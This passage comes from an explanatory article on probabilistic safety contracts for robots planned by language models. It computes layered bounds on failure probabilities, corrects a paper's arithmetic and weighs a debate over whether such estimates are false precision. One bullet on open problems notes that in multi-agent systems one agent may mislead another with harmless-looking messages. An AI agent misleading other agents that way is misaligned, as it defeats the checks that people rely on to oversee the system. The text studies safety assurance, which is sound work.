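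Each layer has a probabilistic contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with at least a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee, that the plan is authorised, is the operational layer's assumption, and so on down the chain. Without assuming independence, the probability that all three guarantees hold is at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95 for the user layer, 0.90 for the operational layer and 0.92 for the functional layer, which give a lower bound of 0.77. As with the braking robot, the calculation adds the failure probabilities, which total 0.23 here. The weakest layer again has the largest effect on the bound. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 increases it only to 0.73.

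A less cautious formula multiplies each layer's probability of success, given that the earlier layers succeeded: 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. The second and third factors are higher than before because the user layer is supposed to remove some plans that would cause trouble later, though whether it does is an empirical question.

Two of the paper's calculations need correcting. One formula, which adds back the chance that pairs of layers fail together, gives an upper limit on safety, but the paper presents it as a lower limit. In the paper's example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826. The 0.857 figure is also meant to be exact, but it implies that the user and operational layers fail together 4.3 percent of the time, whereas the 0.826 figure assumes 2 percent.

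These contracts also give a weaker guarantee about the planner than Wan and colleagues' theorem does. Bensalem and colleagues say that when developers update the language model, the contracts keep their structure but engineers have to measure all the probabilities again. That is reasonable for the user layer, since how often it lets a bad plan through depends on which plans it receives. The functional layer could avoid the new measurements if it certified a whole set of safe commands.

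Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates", and name several problems that remain open:

- Estimating the probabilities from operating records is difficult, because each step of a language model's work depends on the steps before it, and standard statistics assumes independent samples. If the same model supports several layers, one weakness may also disable them all. Existing methods handle parts of this problem, but none handles all of it.
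- A conventional contract promises nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. This requires a way to measure the violation, which is easy for a distance of 0.28 m instead of 0.3 m but has no accepted solution for the meaning of a plan.
- When several agents work together, one may mislead another with messages that look harmless. The user layer checks instructions from a person and does not certify what other agents send. A further layer would have to trace each instruction back to someone with the authority to give it.

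### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A sceptic can object that such calculations make guesses look like measurements. Nobody has collected 100 verified safety layers and counted how many contained a fault, so the figure of 0.01 for the layer's program is an opinion. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose in practice. The objection is even stronger for harms that nobody has thought of. A manufacturer could also lower its guesses until the total met a customer's target. And the contracts example shows that a result can be given to three decimal places even when its inputs contradict each other.

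Littlewood and Rushby reply that the numbers represent assessors' beliefs, and that stating them lets others check each step of the reasoning. An assessor who approves a robot without numbers has still judged that its risk is low enough, but nobody else can see which part of the judgement to question. They also choose assumptions that overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* extends this approach by showing how to update a cautious starting figure as a system handles demands without failing, and discusses the difficulties of this reasoning.

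The reply works when the decision doesn't depend on the guess. If the engineers' figure for a bypass were 100 times too low, correcting it would raise the braking robot's total by only 0.001, so it isn't worth arguing over. But if the chance of a fault in the layer's program were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the total would more than double. A guess that affects the total that much needs better evidence, such as a second team's review of the proof and the code.

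The reply is weakest for s. The 60 shifts without injury limit the rate of harms common enough to show up in 60 shifts, under one planner and in one warehouse. They provide little evidence about harms such as the robot blocking a doorway during a fire alarm. Adding 0.05 for such harms to the other entries and reporting a total of 0.076 would suggest that someone had measured them.

The manufacturer can avoid this by reporting the two kinds of risk separately. For violations of the 0.3 m rule, it can state a limit of about 0.03 per shift that holds for any planner, and mark the entries for the wiring and the program as judgements. For other harms, it can publish the record of the 60 shifts, name the planner used, and list the hazards it considered and the doubts it could not resolve.
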